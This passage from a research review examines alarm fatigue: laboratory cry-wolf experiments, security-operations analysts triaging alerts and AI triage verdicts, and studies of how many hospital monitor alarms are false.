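Participants readily accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but refused a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues had expected few checks whether 90% of alarms were false or 90% were true, because a person who knows either rate is equally well informed. They suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse, or that people find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following the system than one made by ignoring it.

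This caution slowed participants down. In the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, they placed about 14 fewer orders per block than in the first experiment and so lost about 21 points. At a PPV of 10%, the improvement from 90% to 98% correct on 42 alarms was worth only about 13 points. At 30%, the improvement was worth about 47. These estimates are rough because they compare different people and the lost time includes checks on containers with a green light. Still, they suggest that checking produced a good net gain in points when three in ten alarms were true, but probably not when one in ten was.

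In a third experiment, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds instead of eight. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check and gave another 60 students an extra task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. Each completed cycle earned 7.5 points. At a PPV of 10%, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% or 50%, checking was still the most common response. At 70% or 90%, participants mostly obeyed the alarm at once.

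The slower check and the extra task increased what participants gave up to check by about the same amount. The slower check took about 75% longer. With the extra task, participants earned about 163 points per block from their other work, up from about 92 in the second experiment, so they lost about 75% more points for every eight seconds away from it. Yet only the extra task brought back the cry-wolf effect. Being busy may therefore discourage checking more than the value of the lost time would justify. The evidence is thin, because the groups had only 12 people each and the coolant task included waiting periods when participants lost little by checking. But it fits earlier work by Bliss and Dunn, cited by Manzey and colleagues, in which a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

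### Learning to ignore alarms when checks are expensive

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gave 125 students alarms with the same hit and false-positive rates as those in the chemical plant, but made them much more burdensome to check. Acting as drone operators, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross and had to report any person they saw in a set of four surveillance images. They could not see the tracking task and the images at the same time. At the start of each 10-second trial, an automated aid announced whether there was a threat.

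Five groups of 25 participants worked with aids whose positive predictive values (PPVs) ranged from 18% to 67%. Nobody told them how reliable their aid was, but after each of the 100 trials they learned whether they had been right. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

| PPV | Ignored the alarm without checking | Obeyed it without checking | Checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% → 36% | 26% → 6% | 66% → 59% |
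| 33% | 5% → 28% | 32% → 18% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 0% → 5% | 15% → 29% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 5% → 7% | 30% → 53% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 2% → 2% | 34% → 54% | 65% → 44% |

Participants with the least reliable aid quickly learned to ignore more of its alarms. They heard about 11 alarms in each set of 25 trials, and ignored 8% of them in the first set and 31% in the second.

Participants were also learning to do what earned the most points. They scored about four points less on tracking in trials where they checked the images, and a correct report earned at most five. At a PPV of 18%, ignoring an alarm therefore earned about 4.1 points on average, and checking it earned about one. Schuler calculated that checking was not worthwhile at any PPV in the experiment. The four-point loss is only an estimate, because participants chose when to check, and the trials they checked may have differed from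 the others in other ways.

Even so, many participants kept checking alarms. The group with a PPV of 18% still checked 59% of them at the end. The group with a PPV of 46% learned to obey more alarms, although ignoring them would have earned slightly more. People in these experiments responded to incentives, but slowly and with a strong bias toward taking alarms seriously.

The contrast with the chemical plant experiment matters for hospitals and SOCs because it shows that people can ignore alarms even when they have a way to check them. Checks in both experiments gave perfect information. Almost everyone kept checking when a check cost a small part of what a correct decision earned, but participants ignored over a third of the least reliable alarms when it cost about 80% of that amount.

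### Whether false alarms also damage reliance

Meyer's theory predicts that false alarms will reduce compliance but not reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction with 32 students, who earned $9 an hour plus bonuses. The students tracked a target with a joystick and watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value went outside a range that changed every 30 seconds.

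Some students received no alerts. Others heard a synthesized voice when the system detected a failure, and they knew which kind of mistake, if any, the system tended to make. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure.

| Alert | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.9 |
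| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.9 |

Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took more than twice as long to report failures as students with no alert, and were less accurate at telling failures from normal readings. The cry-wolf effect slowed their responses, but they still reported 93% of the failures that the alert signaled. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were double-checking the gauge before agreeing with the alert. Even so, the students agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

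Misses had no such effect on compliance. When the miss-prone alert did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as those with a perfect alert.

Surprisingly, students whose alert was prone to false alarms tracked worse even before any alarm sounded. Their average tracking error was 243 units, compared with between 98 and 131 for students with a perfect alert or none. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded, but they were apparently looking at the gauge anyway. The false alarms had therefore reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

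Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, the alert that was prone to false alarms gave a spoken warning in 72 of the 80 trials, and these interruptions alone may have disturbed the tracking. Second, false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole device. Third, students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This last explanation is plausible because an alarm was almost certain to come within 12 seconds, and it would mean that the students were anticipating alarms rather than doubting that silence meant nothing was wrong.

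Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their second experiment, nine out of ten alarms were false for participants with a PPV of 10%, yet these participants hardly ever checked a container with a green light. But the design could have hidden an effect. Because the researchers changed the PPV by changing the base rate, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights, with an NPV of 98%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to settle this question.

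Wiczorek and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the negative predictive value (NPV) at 90% while comparing alarms that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Participants measurably relied on the "no target" signal only when 95% of the alarms were right. Feedback after each trial made misses as visible as false alarms, so the result cannot be due simply to people overlooking misses. This is the best evidence that false alarms can damage reliance, although it comes from students searching blurred images for a digit.

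In some conditions, extra false alarms do more good than harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had two groups of 12 student pilots fly a simple tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. For one group, the standard alert gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. For the other, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold, which produced 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots with the lower threshold distinguished dangerous aircraft from harmless ones much better (a d′ of 3.4 instead of 1.9) and tracked more accurately. Their responses were up to a second slower in some conditions, but not slower overall.

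This result is a warning against judging an alarm only by its false alarms, but it is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless, because the PPV fell only from about 78% to just over 70% while the number of misses fell by more than half. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large improvement in accuracy, and they caution that the slight cry-wolf effect might grow if the PPV fell well below 50%.

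The experiments support part of Meyer's theory. Misses have little effect on compliance, which depends mainly on the PPV. But the theory's claim that false alarms don't affect reliance is too strong. When false alarms are frequent, people may lose some of the confidence in the alarm's silence that a low threshold was supposed to give them.

### What pooled results add

Schuler also combined results from 22 publications, published up to June 2021, in which people worked on at least two tasks with an imperfect alarm. For each percentage point that the PPV rose, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about three quarters of a point. This estimate comes from 93 results in 12 publications, so the general tendency to obey reliable alarms more often does not depend on one laboratory.

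There is much less evidence on how often people check whether an alarm is real. Based on only three publications, the checking rate fell by about half a percentage point for each percentage-point rise in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real. Above a PPV of about 70%, people obeyed alarms without checking more often than they checked them. These are averages, so they don't show that any individual switches from checking to obeying at that point.

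Some studies record only whether a person's final answer agreed with the alarm, which can't show whether the person trusted it. Agreement rises with the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), but Schuler points out that it would do so even if participants could see the truth on a second screen. A person who ignored the alarm and always found the right answer would agree with 90% of alarms when 90% were true.

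In an earlier analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies to find out how good an automated aid must be before people perform better with it than without it. They found no statistically reliable relationship between the aid's benefit and its PPV, hit rate or false-positive rate. Only the overall percentage of correct outputs predicted the benefit. The aid became helpful at about 65% correct, but the data were so noisy that the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 72%.

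This doesn't contradict the experiments on compliance, because a person can respond sensibly to the PPV and still gain or lose overall for other reasons, such as the time checks take. With only 12 varied studies, the analysis could also have missed a real relationship. But the analysis does show that people can respond to fewer alarms without performing worse. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the people who ignored the most alarms in the low-PPV groups made the most correct decisions.

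The 65% figure is of little use outside the laboratory because it depends on how many non-events researchers count. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% test if they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none.

### From students to nurses and analysts

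The laboratory alarms were far more reliable than many real ones. None of these experiments used a PPV below 10%, whereas only 1.0% of the heart-rate alarms that Bonafide and colleagues recorded in intensive care were actionable. The experiments provide no evidence about how people respond at 1%, so extending the downward trend that far would be extrapolation. In the one experiment that combined a 10% PPV with a quick check and an additional task, people were already ignoring most alarms.

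Real dangers were also frequent. In the chemical plant, even the group with the lowest PPV met a genuine alarm about every three minutes. A participant with that PPV had less than a 1% chance of hearing 50 false alarms in a row, which may be routine for a security analyst. The students also learned how reliable the alarm was from practice, explicit figures, or feedback after each trial. Nurses and analysts usually have to judge reliability without most of this help, so their behavior probably tracks PPV less closely than the students' did.

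Small and equal stakes probably made participants too willing to ignore alarms. Manzey and colleagues say this about their first experiment, in which a miss was penalized no more than a false alarm. A miss on a ward can be fatal, so most nurses will probably respond on much less evidence. On the other hand, answering an alarm in the chemical plant took only a few clicks. Real responses often take much more work, so the experiments may overstate how readily people respond to even a good alarm.

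The sessions were short as well. A block in the chemical plant experiment lasted 13 minutes, and Schuler's 100 trials took less than 20 minutes in total. Experiments this short provide little evidence about tiredness at the end of a 12-hour shift or habits that build up over years. They also leave out colleagues, supervisors, and the fear of an inquiry.

The use of student volunteers limits some conclusions more than others. Because the experiments randomly assigned people to more or less reliable alarms, they give good evidence that a low PPV by itself can make people ignore alarms or answer them more slowly. This tendency often reflects good judgment, so there is no obvious reason why training would remove it altogether. But training, experience and the seriousness of a miss could easily change the PPV at which it begins, so the laboratory figures of 25%, 39% or 50% are not suitable as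 safety limits in a hospital or SOC.

The benefit of a quick check is harder to generalize, because every check in the chemical plant and drone tasks showed whether the alarm was real. An analyst who examines a suspicious login may find nothing conclusive after 10 minutes. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove before people will keep using it.

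## Experiments with security alerts

Experiments with security alerts mostly measure how often people reach the right verdict from evidence that they have to interpret and can misread.

### Logins from two distant cities

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 52 volunteers played junior analysts. Most were students in two courses at a university in North Carolina. Each alert reported "impossible travel", meaning one user had logged in from two cities too quickly to have traveled between them. Participants had to escalate each alert to a senior analyst, dismiss it, or answer "I don't know".

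Roden and Layman modeled the alerts on real ones from the university's network (*Cry Wolf: Toward an Experimentation Platform*, 2020). In one true alarm, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers, which suggests two different people. In one false alarm, the logins came from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, but the Miami login went through a mobile network. A phone can connect through its home country while its owner is abroad, so this was probably one traveler.

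Participants practiced on five alerts with model answers. They could also consult a "playbook" of typical travel times and advice on how to read the evidence. Nobody told them how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right. Each group judged 50 alerts, of which 25 were false alarms in one group and 43 in the other. Layman and Roden call these percentages (50% and 86%) "false alarm rates", but they are the percentages of alerts that were false.

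After excluding one inattentive participant, the researchers had 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time to judge all the alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

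The third row shows the analyst's precision, the PPV of a decision to escalate. Layman and Roden describe it as 47% lower in the second group, but it was 47 percentage points lower, or 59% in relative terms. The second group also took 40% longer. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true attacks found was not.

The time result is weaker than it looks. Roden's 2019 thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, which first reported the experiment, describes a mistake in handing out login codes that put all 20 students from an information security course in the 50% group. Most of the 11 individual volunteers were in the other group, and the volunteers were slow, averaging 23.6 minutes. If all 11 were in that group, its other members averaged about 16 minutes, and excluding the volunteers shrinks the gap between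 the group means from 5.3 minutes to about two. That is the largest correction consistent with the figures, but the true effect of the false alarms could lie within a wide range.

### How much of the fall in precision is arithmetic

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the analyst. On average, the first group escalated 78% of true alarms, and its overall score of 75% implies that it also escalated about 28% of false ones. Someone with exactly those habits would do the following with each set of alerts:

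| | 25 true, 25 false | 7 true, 43 false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| False alarms escalated | 7 | 12 |
| Precision | 74% | 31% |

The difference in base rate alone therefore lowers precision by about 42 points, which accounts for essentially all of the fall that Layman and Roden observed (47 points between the medians and 38 between the means). The second group's scores imply that it escalated about 23% of its false alarms, a slightly smaller share than the first group, so seeing more false alarms had not made people worse at recognizing them.

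The junior analysts judged about three quarters of the alerts correctly in both groups, although Layman and Roden suggest that an alert system with a false-alarm share of only 50% would make analysts significantly more accurate. Such a system would certainly save the senior analyst work, because fewer of the escalated alerts would be false. If only one alarm in 100 were true and the junior analysts were no more or less accurate, fewer than 3% of the alerts they escalated would be true.

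The same confusion affects Roden's conclusion about experience. The two participants with a background in cybersecurity had a precision of 77%, much higher than that of the other participants, and Roden took this as a sign that experience helps. But both were in the 50% group, where average precision was 75%.

The result for missed attacks depends on how the researchers labeled the alarms. In his thesis, Roden counted only two of the second group's 50 alarms as true, and the later papers count seven, so five alarms evidently changed from false to true. By the thesis's count, the second group caught 98% of true alarms and the first group 84%. Roden concluded that false alarms might teach analysts what normal activity looks like and so make attacks stand out. By the later count, applied to the same answers, the second group's average was 69%, below the first group's 78%. Because there were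 so few true alarms and the researchers revised the labels, the experiment can't settle whether false alarms make analysts miss more attacks.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested much rarer attacks, using emails instead of alerts. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), they gave 30 undergraduates a short training on phishing (emails that trick people into harmful actions) and then 300 emails to handle. Participants could download attachments, reply with attachments, or report an email as suspicious. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and participants were not told which percentage applied.

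Participants detected attacks least accurately when only 1% of emails were malicious. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can occur without people losing trust in an alarm. However, each participant saw only three attacks at the 1% rate, so missing one lowered that person's detection rate by 33 percentage points.

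Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automatic filters make people more likely to fall for the attacks that remain. Better filters can still reduce the number of successful attacks. If a filter cuts the number of attacks from 60 to three, at most three can succeed, which is fewer than before unless people were already stopping at least 95% of the 60.

The prevalence effect might explain why Layman and Roden found no clear change in the share of attacks caught. In their harder condition, 14% of the alarms were true, and they suggest that detection suffers only when true alarms are much rarer. They also summarize an experiment by Dutt and others (2012) in which participants practiced on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then all judged a set in which 32% were. Those who had practiced with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false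 alarms. Analysts who rarely see an attack may therefore become less able to recognize one, as well as less inclined to expect one.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases with their usual tools. The cases came from alarms that the same SOC had received weeks earlier. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true and explain why in their own words.

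The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled scan by the SOC's vulnerability scanner as harmless, and eight explained it correctly. In another case, a firewall rule allowed a group of software developers to make the connections that had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts called it a false alarm, but only one gave the right reason. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the database of company equipment.

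The 83% accuracy should be compared with 67%, the score for dismissing every alert, because four of the six cases were false alarms. The other two were real threats, a connection to an attacker's server and a malicious script. The analysts wrongly dismissed these in four of 24 decisions. Security software had already blocked both threats, which may have made the decision seem less important. One of the four false alarms may also have been real. The paper classifies the Windows network traffic in that case as harmless, but in a footnote it describes the alarm as true and says the machine should never have produced the traffic. If the footnote is right, accuracy falls to 75%.

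Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 exercise by Kersten and others, in which four analysts judged ten alerts each. Those analysts were right in 36 of 40 decisions and took a median of 10 minutes per alert, although they had to think aloud, which probably slowed them down. The analysts in the Moosmann study had about five minutes per case, and most said this was too short.

This matters for any safeguard that requires a human to approve a machine's decision. An approval system's log usually contains the yes or no, and in this exercise those answers would have looked fairly good. Moosmann and colleagues believe that the analysts often relied on intuition or on a sense of what normally happens in their network. That works well for familiar false alarms, but it is much less useful when approval is needed most, which is when an attack resembles normal activity or the machine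 makes a kind of mistake the approver has never seen.

The weak explanations do not prove that the analysts were guessing. Experts can recognize a pattern without being able to describe it, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have understood a case but explained it poorly. The researchers also set a high standard, rejecting explanations that only repeated the name of the alert. A better test would give analysts cases in which the familiar pattern points to the wrong answer.

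### When an AI model gives the first verdict

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) did something close to this by planting wrong advice. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the product being tested, an AI agent that classifies emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups. One saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, one had no AI, and one received the emails in an order based on the AI's verdicts without knowing it.

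Each analyst judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono created one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "not malicious" verdict for each analyst and gave plausible reasons for both verdicts. The analysts who saw the advice knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right. The table shows how many analysts judged the email correctly.

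| AI verdict | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 82% | 88% |
| "Not malicious", right | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 83% | 54% |

Analysts followed wrong "not malicious" advice 46% of the time, while 17% of those without advice made the same mistake. They followed wrong "malicious" advice 54% of the time, but 48% of analysts without advice also judged those harmless emails malicious. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts. The six-point difference was not statistically significant, but each person saw only one such email, so the true effect could plausibly be as large as 25 points.

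These rates imply that advice raised accuracy from about 68% to 83%. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails, but analysts with advice wrongly flagged about three harmless emails, compared with about seven for analysts without it. The AI alone, with its two planted mistakes, would have been right 92% of the time. In an average queue, analysts corrected one of the AI's two wrong verdicts and overruled about three of its 23 right ones.

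If the AI had needed the analysts' approval to block emails as malicious, they would have stopped 46% of the mistaken blocks and 12% of the justified ones. Out of 80 justified and 20 mistaken proposals, about 70 and 11 would go ahead. Requiring approval would therefore raise the share of justified blocks from 80% to 87%, but let about 10 more malicious emails through.

Analysts who had the AI's advice took about 50 minutes to finish the whole queue, and those without it took about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono labels these figures as seconds per email, but they fit his other timings only as minutes for the queue. His headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, assumes that nobody reviews the emails the AI classifies as harmless, so no analyst would see an attack it missed. About 83% of the gain comes from that assumption.

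The way an AI presents its advice may also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each. They were right 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence level, 71% when it gave only written reasons, and 82% when it showed both. Average times ranged from 17 to 21 seconds per alert. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so these results can't show whether the advice helped.

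*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study at a university SOC, gives some idea of how analysts use such advice in real work. Six experienced student analysts handled 108 real tickets with an AI agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports. They reused at least part of its text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. They removed its recommended action from 10 of the 30 tickets it called malicious. They accepted its advice to do nothing all 38 times it called an alert benign.

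That pattern resembles Bono's, because analysts were more likely to question advice to act than advice not to act. But nobody independently checked the benign verdicts, so the pattern could mean that those verdicts were right. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, but they compared recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes manually.

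The analysts hardly used the agent until it began to attach screenshots of its evidence, which let them verify a claim without repeating the search. Making verification easier may also reduce blind agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's data-labeling mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

AI advice may now be better than the advice in Bono's trial. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that an AI system called AIDA missed seven of 225 attacks in a set of 1,247 alerts. A person checking its dismissals would be looking for those seven attacks among what may be hundreds of correctly dismissed alerts. The prevalence effect could then make the AI's mistakes harder to catch as they become rarer. None of these experiments tested that directly.

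### Participants who could not ignore an alert

Most of these studies are small, and the participants in the two oldest were almost all students, who may handle AI advice differently from professionals. In an experiment outside security operations, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. Bono's trial, by contrast, had a large sample of working analysts, and they still followed about half of the wrong advice.

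The experimental sessions were also short. Layman and Roden's participants finished in about 15 minutes, and Bono's took less than an hour. Participants in the first study made decisions faster as they went on, which could reflect practice or tiredness.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments gave participants a fixed list and expected a verdict on every item, so the response rate could hardly fall. Layman and Roden's second group spent longer on each alert rather than giving up. But these participants had no time limit and no other work, whereas extra work led people in the chemical plant experiments to ignore alarms they could have checked.

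Requiring analysts to respond doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, however. Bono's analysts could not skip any emails, but when the AI wrongly called an email harmless, they missed nearly three times as many attacks as analysts working alone. In a SOC where someone must approve or reject every proposed action, alert fatigue might therefore appear as quick agreement, which response rates would not reveal.

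## Records of how many alarms are false

In the laboratory experiments, at most nine alarms in ten were false. Records from hospitals and SOCs show whether the share is higher or lower in practice. Bedside monitors and network sensors can store every alarm they raise, but deciding which alarms were false takes much longer than counting them. Most published percentages come from a small part of a log or from a rule used in place of human judgment.

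### One month in five intensive care units

The largest set of hospital alarms that experts have checked one by one comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for heart rhythm, 612,927 for vital signs outside their limits, and 791,632 for technical problems such as a failed electrode.

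Most of these alarms made no sound, because the hospital had set the monitors to show them only as text. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

The researchers judged only 12,671 alarms, 0.5% of the total and about 3% of the audible ones. These were all the alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. Four nurse scientists examined the stored recording for each alarm, using seven electrical views of the heart (leads) and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen signals. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. They judged 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms false, meaning that the rhythm named by the monitor had not occurred. Drew and colleagues call this figure a false positive rate, but it is a false-alarm share.

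The share differed greatly between the six types. In the table, a ventricular beat is one that starts in the heart's lower chambers.

| Alarm | What it reports | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
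| Pause | No beat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 6 ventricular beats, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Asystole | No beat for about 5 or 6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic activity instead of heartbeats | 158 | 32.3% |

Two in three ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, so a nurse who assumed that nine in ten alarms of every type were false would be badly wrong about these. The ventricular fibrillation figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 19 patients.

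A single patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%, so the overall false alarm rate of 88.8% depends partly on that patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The 187 alarms per bed and the 88.8% describe different sets of alarms. On average, the monitors gave one confirmed false rhythm alarm for every four hours that a patient was connected. But 97% of the audible alarms were never judged true or false.

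### Why the monitors raised so many alarms

Many of the false alarms came from software that failed to detect real heartbeats. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a weak electrical signal in six leads and an adequate one in the seventh. The monitor undercounted the beats and sounded alarms for a slowed or stopped heart. Heartbeats were visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, so software that used all seven leads could have avoided most of them. GE Healthcare made the monitors and paid for the study, so its funding is unlikely to explain this criticism of its software.

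Unsuitable settings caused many more alarms. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers) and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, with the alarm limit set at 130. Over six days, the monitor gave 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the high heart rate, together 211 an hour. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have silenced the rhythm alarm and raised the heart rate limit to 150. Staff had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients who had pacemakers. Without this mode, the software can mistake paced beats for a dangerous rhythm.

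Movement also caused false alarms. In one recording, rhythmic motion, probably from a patient brushing their teeth, looked like ventricular tachycardia in six leads while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. But the signal was poor in only 9% of the false alarms, so fresh electrodes, a common recommendation, would probably not have prevented most of them.

Some alarms were accurate but outdated. The most common type, with 854,901 alarms, was for extra ventricular beats. Hospitals treated these beats with drugs until a 1989 trial found that patients who received the drugs died more often than those who received a placebo. The San Francisco monitors still recorded the beats but made no sound.

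Even the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia rarely required treatment. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 of the 3,861 alarms as true, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the remaining 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treating the rhythm. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. About 0.3% of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms were both true and for an episode long enough to treat.

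A nurse can't tell at the first beep whether an episode will last. Drew and colleagues reject delaying the alarm by 30 seconds, because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest. They suggest 10 seconds instead, which would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms. The hospital also silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment even when it is real, and expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

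### Newer hospital counts

A newborn unit in Nairobi had a similar problem with simpler equipment. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) analyzed 16,212 hours of oxygen and pulse readings from 49 premature babies there. The monitors gave 565,413 alarms, 44% of them audible. A typical baby's monitor sounded about nine times an hour.

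Alarm settings were again a large part of the problem. Half of all oxygen readings fell outside the limits of 85% and 96%, and almost nine in ten of those were above 96%. Staff did not always follow the study protocol's recommendation to switch off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen.

Nobody judged whether the Nairobi alarms were true. Masabo and colleagues report that 87% lasted 30 seconds or less and infer that many of these needed no action. This is plausible, since a premature baby's readings fluctuate and a sensor on a moving foot produces errors. But an alarm can also be short because a nurse came quickly. The monitors also waited 15 seconds before sounding, so a brief alarm could follow a longer period of abnormal readings. The 87% therefore doesn't show what share of the alarms were false.

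*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, by Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin (2025), sets out rules that label an alarm actionable if a suitable treatment followed. A low-oxygen alarm counts if staff increased breathing support within 30 minutes or gave a relevant drug within 15. A heart rate or blood pressure alarm counts only if staff changed the patient's drugs within 15 minutes.

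Their database holds 13.5 million alarms from 7,163 intensive care patients, and the rules apply to about half of them. At the researchers' speed of more than 1,000 alarms a minute, a computer could label that half in about five days. The largest hand-checked set they found in their review of earlier work was the 12,671 alarms from San Francisco. Klopfenstein and colleagues present a method and don't report what share of alarms at their own hospital were actionable. Citing four studies published between 1994 and 2010, they put the actionable share in intensive care generally below 23%.

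Such labels can be wrong in both directions. The input form in the hospital's record software rounded nearly 60% of drug times down to the nearest five minutes, so a drug given at 10:04 in response to an alarm at 10:02 would be recorded at 10:00, before the alarm. Intensive care patients also receive frequent adjustments, and some will follow an alarm by coincidence. And the rules don't count checking the patient or replacing a sensor as an intervention.

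A more serious flaw for research on alarm fatigue is that the method labels an alarm non-actionable if no treatment follows, even if a nurse ignored a real emergency. A unit whose staff had stopped responding would therefore appear to have an unusually high share of non-actionable alarms, even if its monitors were no worse than those in other units.

### Where "72 to 99% false" comes from

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients* says that 72–99% of alarms from hospital monitors, pumps and other machines are false. The range dates back to at least 2013, when Sendelbach and Funk's nursing article *Alarm fatigue: a patient safety concern* attributed it to earlier research. Its endpoints are the lowest and highest results from separate studies, so it is not an estimate for an average hospital or a margin of error around one.

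Other sources give similar ranges but define the alarms differently. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, say that 80–99% of heart monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". This range covers fewer machines but more kinds of unwanted alarm. *A State of Alarm Research Advances for Medical Warning Systems*, an article in the trade magazine 24x7, cites an estimate that 85–99% of intensive care alarms require no action, which it credits to experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation and US regulators.

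The share of alarms counted as false depends on the definition, as a 1994 study by Lawless, *Crying wolf*, shows. Staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in seven days. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, they classed 68% as false, 26% as caused by staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5% as significant, meaning that the alarm led to a change in treatment. Later papers combine the first two groups and report that over 94% of the alarms were clinically unimportant. Counting only the alarms that staff called false gives 68%, which is below the often-cited range.

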